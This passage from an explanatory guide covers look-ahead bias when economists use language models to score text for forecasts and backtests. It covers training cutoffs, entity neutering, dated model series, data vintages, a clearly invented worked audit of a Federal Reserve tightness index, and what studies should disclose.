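Using daily instead of annual returns doesn't shorten the wait, because the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller by a factof the square root of the number of trading days in a year, which exactly cancels the gain from having more observations. Adding companies can help by lowering the strategy's risk and so raising its Sharpe ratio, but only if the companies' returns don't all move together.

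Forecasts of economic statistics take even longer to test. An index that forecasts quarterly GDP growth can be checked against only four outcomes a year. After two years, its correlation with growth would have to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, an economist would need about 85 quarters, or 21 years, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A newer model has a later training cutoff, which leaves fewer outcomes to test it on. In early December 2026, GPT-4o has about three years of outcomes after its October 2023 cutoff, enough for an expected t-statistic of 1.8 at a Sharpe ratio of 1. A model with a June 2026 cutoff has five months, enough for only 0.6. An economist who always switches to the newest model will never collect enough outcomes to test any of them. It is better to keep one downloadable model for several years and run newer ones alongside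 it.

### Changing the text or changing the model

In the meantime, the main backtest has to use older documents. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey released on December 3, compares two ways of doing this, changing the text (mainly through entity neutering) and using a chronologically consistent model. The survey applies both to forecasts of share returns from news and gives guidance on which to choose for different kinds of study.

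According to the survey, the size of the bias has to be measured for each application against a benchmark free of the same bias. Comparing two models that were both trained on text that includes the outcomes can't show how much that exposure contributed to their forecasts.

The published tests of the two methods suggest the following division of labor.

| | Changing the text | Changing the model |
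|---|---|---|
| Works only if | No strong model can identify the company or period | No later text slipped into the training data |
| Main cost | Lost context | Weaker reading and short inputs |
| Periods covered | Any | Only those with a dated version |
| Best suited to | Short news items about many companies | Central-bank documents and other text that reveals its own date |

For news about companies, an economist can test a leading model on neutered text and a dated model on the original text. If the results are similar, neither surviving memory nor weak reading is likely to be decisive. If the leading model does much better, it may be because it reads better or because some memory survived the rewriting, and only outcomes from after its cutoff can separate the two explanations.

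### Leaks that a clean model does not stop

A backtest can be contaminated even when the language model has no later knowledge, most commonly because the backtest uses revised statistics. Suppose a statistical agency first estimates a quarter's growth at 1% and later revises it to −1%. A regression that combines the text signal with the revised figure uses information about the downturn that wasn't available at the time of the forecast. To avoid this, the economist can use the figures available on the forecast date, which for many US series are in ALFRED, an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. For the outcome being forecast, either the first release or a later revision can be reasonable, but the economist should choose before seeing the results.

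Web search is harder to control. Kong and colleagues note that search engines rank pages partly by clicks and links that accumulated later, so the ranking reflects what turned out to matter, even if nobody has edited the pages. They cite evidence that searches limited to pages from before 2020 can return material shaped by the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They recommend using archived pages and checking for references to later events. If a language model does the checking, they recommend that it be subject to the same date limit. A model with information about later events would be better at spotting references to them, but its choice of what to remove could depend on the outcome.

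The list of companies also has to match the date, so it should include every company that existed at the time, even those that later failed. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading systems based on language models and found that 48 controlled for this. In 50 of the studies, the test data came later than the data used for fitting, which is necessary but doesn't control what the model learned in pretraining.

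The last leak comes from the economist's own hindsight. Someone who writes a list of inflation words in 2026 will probably include "supply chain" and "transitory", which an economist in 2005 would have had little reason to choose. A word list for 2005 should come from documents of that time. Trying many prompts causes a related problem. With twenty unrelated prompts that have no predictive value, there is a 40% chance that at least one looks significantly positive. Prompts for the same documents give similar scores, so the real chance is lower, but readers can't estimate it unless the economist says how many prompts they tried.

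Even careful researchers make choices that change results. In Pörtner's *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 teams estimated the same causal effect, and differences between teams were often about as large as sampling uncertainty. Giving the teams a shared research design reduced agreement, partly because some didn't follow it correctly. Restricting how they cleaned and prepared the data increased agreement. A backtest plan should therefore specify how to handle documents and data as precisely as it specifies the regression.

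### A worked audit of an invented index

The index and results in this example are invented. An economist wants to publish a monthly index of how tight Federal Reserve communications sound, from January 2005 to December 2025. A language model scores every statement, set of minutes and speech from −1 (loose) to 1 (tight), and the index is the month's average. The economist hopes to claim that the index predicts the next month's change in the two-year Treasury yield. This gives 252 outcomes, from February 2005 to January 2026.

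The audit starts by checking whether the task is what Lopez-Lira and colleagues call "future-invariant", meaning that an analyst would give the same answer with or without knowing what happened next. Counting how often a statement mentions inflation qualifies, but an analyst judging how tight the policy sounds may find a warning in neutral wording if they know that interest rates soon rose. The index relies on such judgments, so it needs tests for memory in addition to the checks on data and hindsight that would be enough for a word count.

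The economist fixes the documents, the prompt and the regression before computing any forecasts. Minutes enter the index in the month they are published, about three weeks after the meeting. The regression controls for unemployment and inflation, using the data vintages available at the end of each month. To put the index on a common scale, the economist subtracts from each month's value the average of all scores up to that month, because the average for the whole period would make the 2005 values depend on documents from 2025. The economist chooses the prompt whose scores best match human labels on documents from before 2005. If two prompts had matched equally well, the economist would have had to report results for both.

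The chosen model is downloadable, has a stated cutoff of December 2023 and was released in June 2024. Its measured boundary, based on recall queries about yields, rate decisions and news, is March 2024, so the stated cutoff is too early. The economist instead uses the release date as the boundary, which leaves 19 clean outcomes, from July 2024 onwards. For a hosted model, the boundary would have been March 2024 plus a wide margin.

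On those 19 outcomes, the index's correlation with the change in yields is 0.12 (95% interval −0.35 to 0.55). With so few outcomes, the true correlation would have to be about 0.6 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The result neither supports nor contradicts the claim. If the correlation had been clearly positive, it would have become the main result, and the older documents would only have provided background.

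The economist therefore turns to the older documents. Federal Reserve statements are recognizable even without names and dates, so the economist changes the model instead of the text. The series from Kelly and colleagues starts with a 2013 version, too late for documents from before 2014. The economist needs a series that goes back to 2004, as ChronoGPT does, and gives each document to the version from the year before it was written. The large model scores the same short excerpts with the same prompt.

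| Invented results | Number of outcomes | Correlation with next month's change in yield |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, through June 2024 | 233 | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.42) |
| Dated versions, through June 2024 | 233 | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.29) |
| Dated versions, without 2008, 2009 and 2022 | 197 | 0.11 (−0.03 to 0.25) |
| Large model, from July 2024 | 19 | 0.12 (−0.35 to 0.55) |

The gap between 0.31 and 0.17 could reflect memory or better reading. To test for memory, the economist gives the large model a recall query about the direction of the yield in each month. The model often recalls the direction correctly, but in the months when it is wrong, its document scores also lean towards the wrong direction, compared with the scores from the dated versions. Better reading is unlikely to cause that, so the economist concludes that memory affects the scores. Without this pattern, better reading would have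 been more plausible, though the large model's result would still have been a pre-cutoff result.

The economist then computes the look-ahead premium and finds that the large model's signals give a forecast error 3.5% lower than those of the dated versions, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −0.4% to 7.4%, and the smallest premium the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 × 2, or 5.6%. The economist can't claim that the premium is zero, for the same reason as in Arunkumar and colleagues' study of Federal Reserve documents. Jingyu He argues in the discussion slides on the LAP test that the open question is how much of the apparent predictability comes from contamination. Here, contamination probably explains some of the gap between the two models and may explain all of it.

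The third row of the table weakens the claim further. Without the financial crisis and the rate increases of 2022, the interval for the dated versions includes zero. If the correlation had stayed near 0.17, the economist could have described the relationship as a general one. The final claim should read something like this:

> From February 2005 to June 2024, an index scored by models trained only on earlier text had a correlation of 0.17 with the next month's change in the two-year Treasury yield (95% interval 0.04 to 0.29). The correlation depends heavily on 2008, 2009 and 2022. A larger model gave a correlation of 0.31, but it could recall many of the outcomes, and this recall appears to have affected its scores. The 19 months since its release are too few to test either result.

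### When a new model replaces the old one

A published index also has to remain reliable when the model behind it changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study repeated the test three times over 13 months. A model with the same name showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. Replacements for retired models had the same bias as their predecessors, but its size and form had changed. Providers gave at most six months' notice of changes and retirements, and sometimes none. Scoring policy text is a different task, so the changes there could be larger or smaller.

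Test results for one model may not apply to its successor either. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released from July 2024 to September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% had weakened. These findings were about behavior such as inventing references, not look-ahead contamination, and contamination could well get worse as models memorize more. But the results are a good reason to repeat the whole audit with each new model instead of citing an old audit.

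Replacing the model can also change an index's past values. Suppose a hosted model with a December 2023 training cutoff scored documents every month during 2025. Its provider then retires it, and the publisher rescores every document since 2005 with a model whose cutoff is June 2026. Some scores will change because the new model interprets the wording differently. But the 2025 documents now predate the model's cutoff, so it may have been trained on text about what followed them. The revised index could then fit the events of 2025 better than the one readers saw at the time. If the publisher overwrites the old values, it loses the only scores produced without later knowledge.

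The publisher should keep the original values permanently, as an archive keeps the first release of GDP, and publish any rescored history as a separate series. To make the old and new models' scores comparable, it can run both models on the same new documents for a while. If the old model averages 0.10 and the new one 0.25, subtracting 0.15 from the new scores gives the two the same average. The documents must date from after both models' training cutoffs, or part of the difference could come from memorization. If the provider gives six months' notice before retiring the old model, the publisher can make only about six monthly comparisons, and without notice it can make none. The publisher of an index that uses a hosted model should therefore run a second model alongside it from the start.

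### What to disclose

Kong and colleagues propose a checklist with pass-or-fail requirements for financial studies that use language models. This works well for questions such as whether the search tool used archived pages. It works less well for memory, where readers need to know how large the effect could be. A paper or published index should give at least the following:

- The exact model version and settings. For a downloaded model, this includes the commit, a code that identifies one saved state of its files, which Chun He gives for the version of ChronoGPT in the study of news embeddings. For a hosted model, Facchini recommends recording the version with every response.
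- The stated cutoff and the measured boundary, with the recall questions behind the measurement.
- Results before and after the boundary, reported separately, with the number of outcomes in each period.
- The baseline's result on the same documents, and how the baseline differs from the main model in size and training.
- The look-ahead premium with its interval, and the smallest premium that the test could reliably detect.
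- Every prompt and word list that the economist tried, the publication date of each document, and the vintage of each statistic.
- For an index, the values as first published and the date of every change of model.

The economist should also publish the code and, where copyright allows, the documents and the model's raw responses. Kelly and colleagues released their data preparation, training and evaluation code, so others can rebuild their models. Outsiders can't rebuild a commercial model after its provider withdraws it, so the saved responses may then be the only way to check how the index was made.
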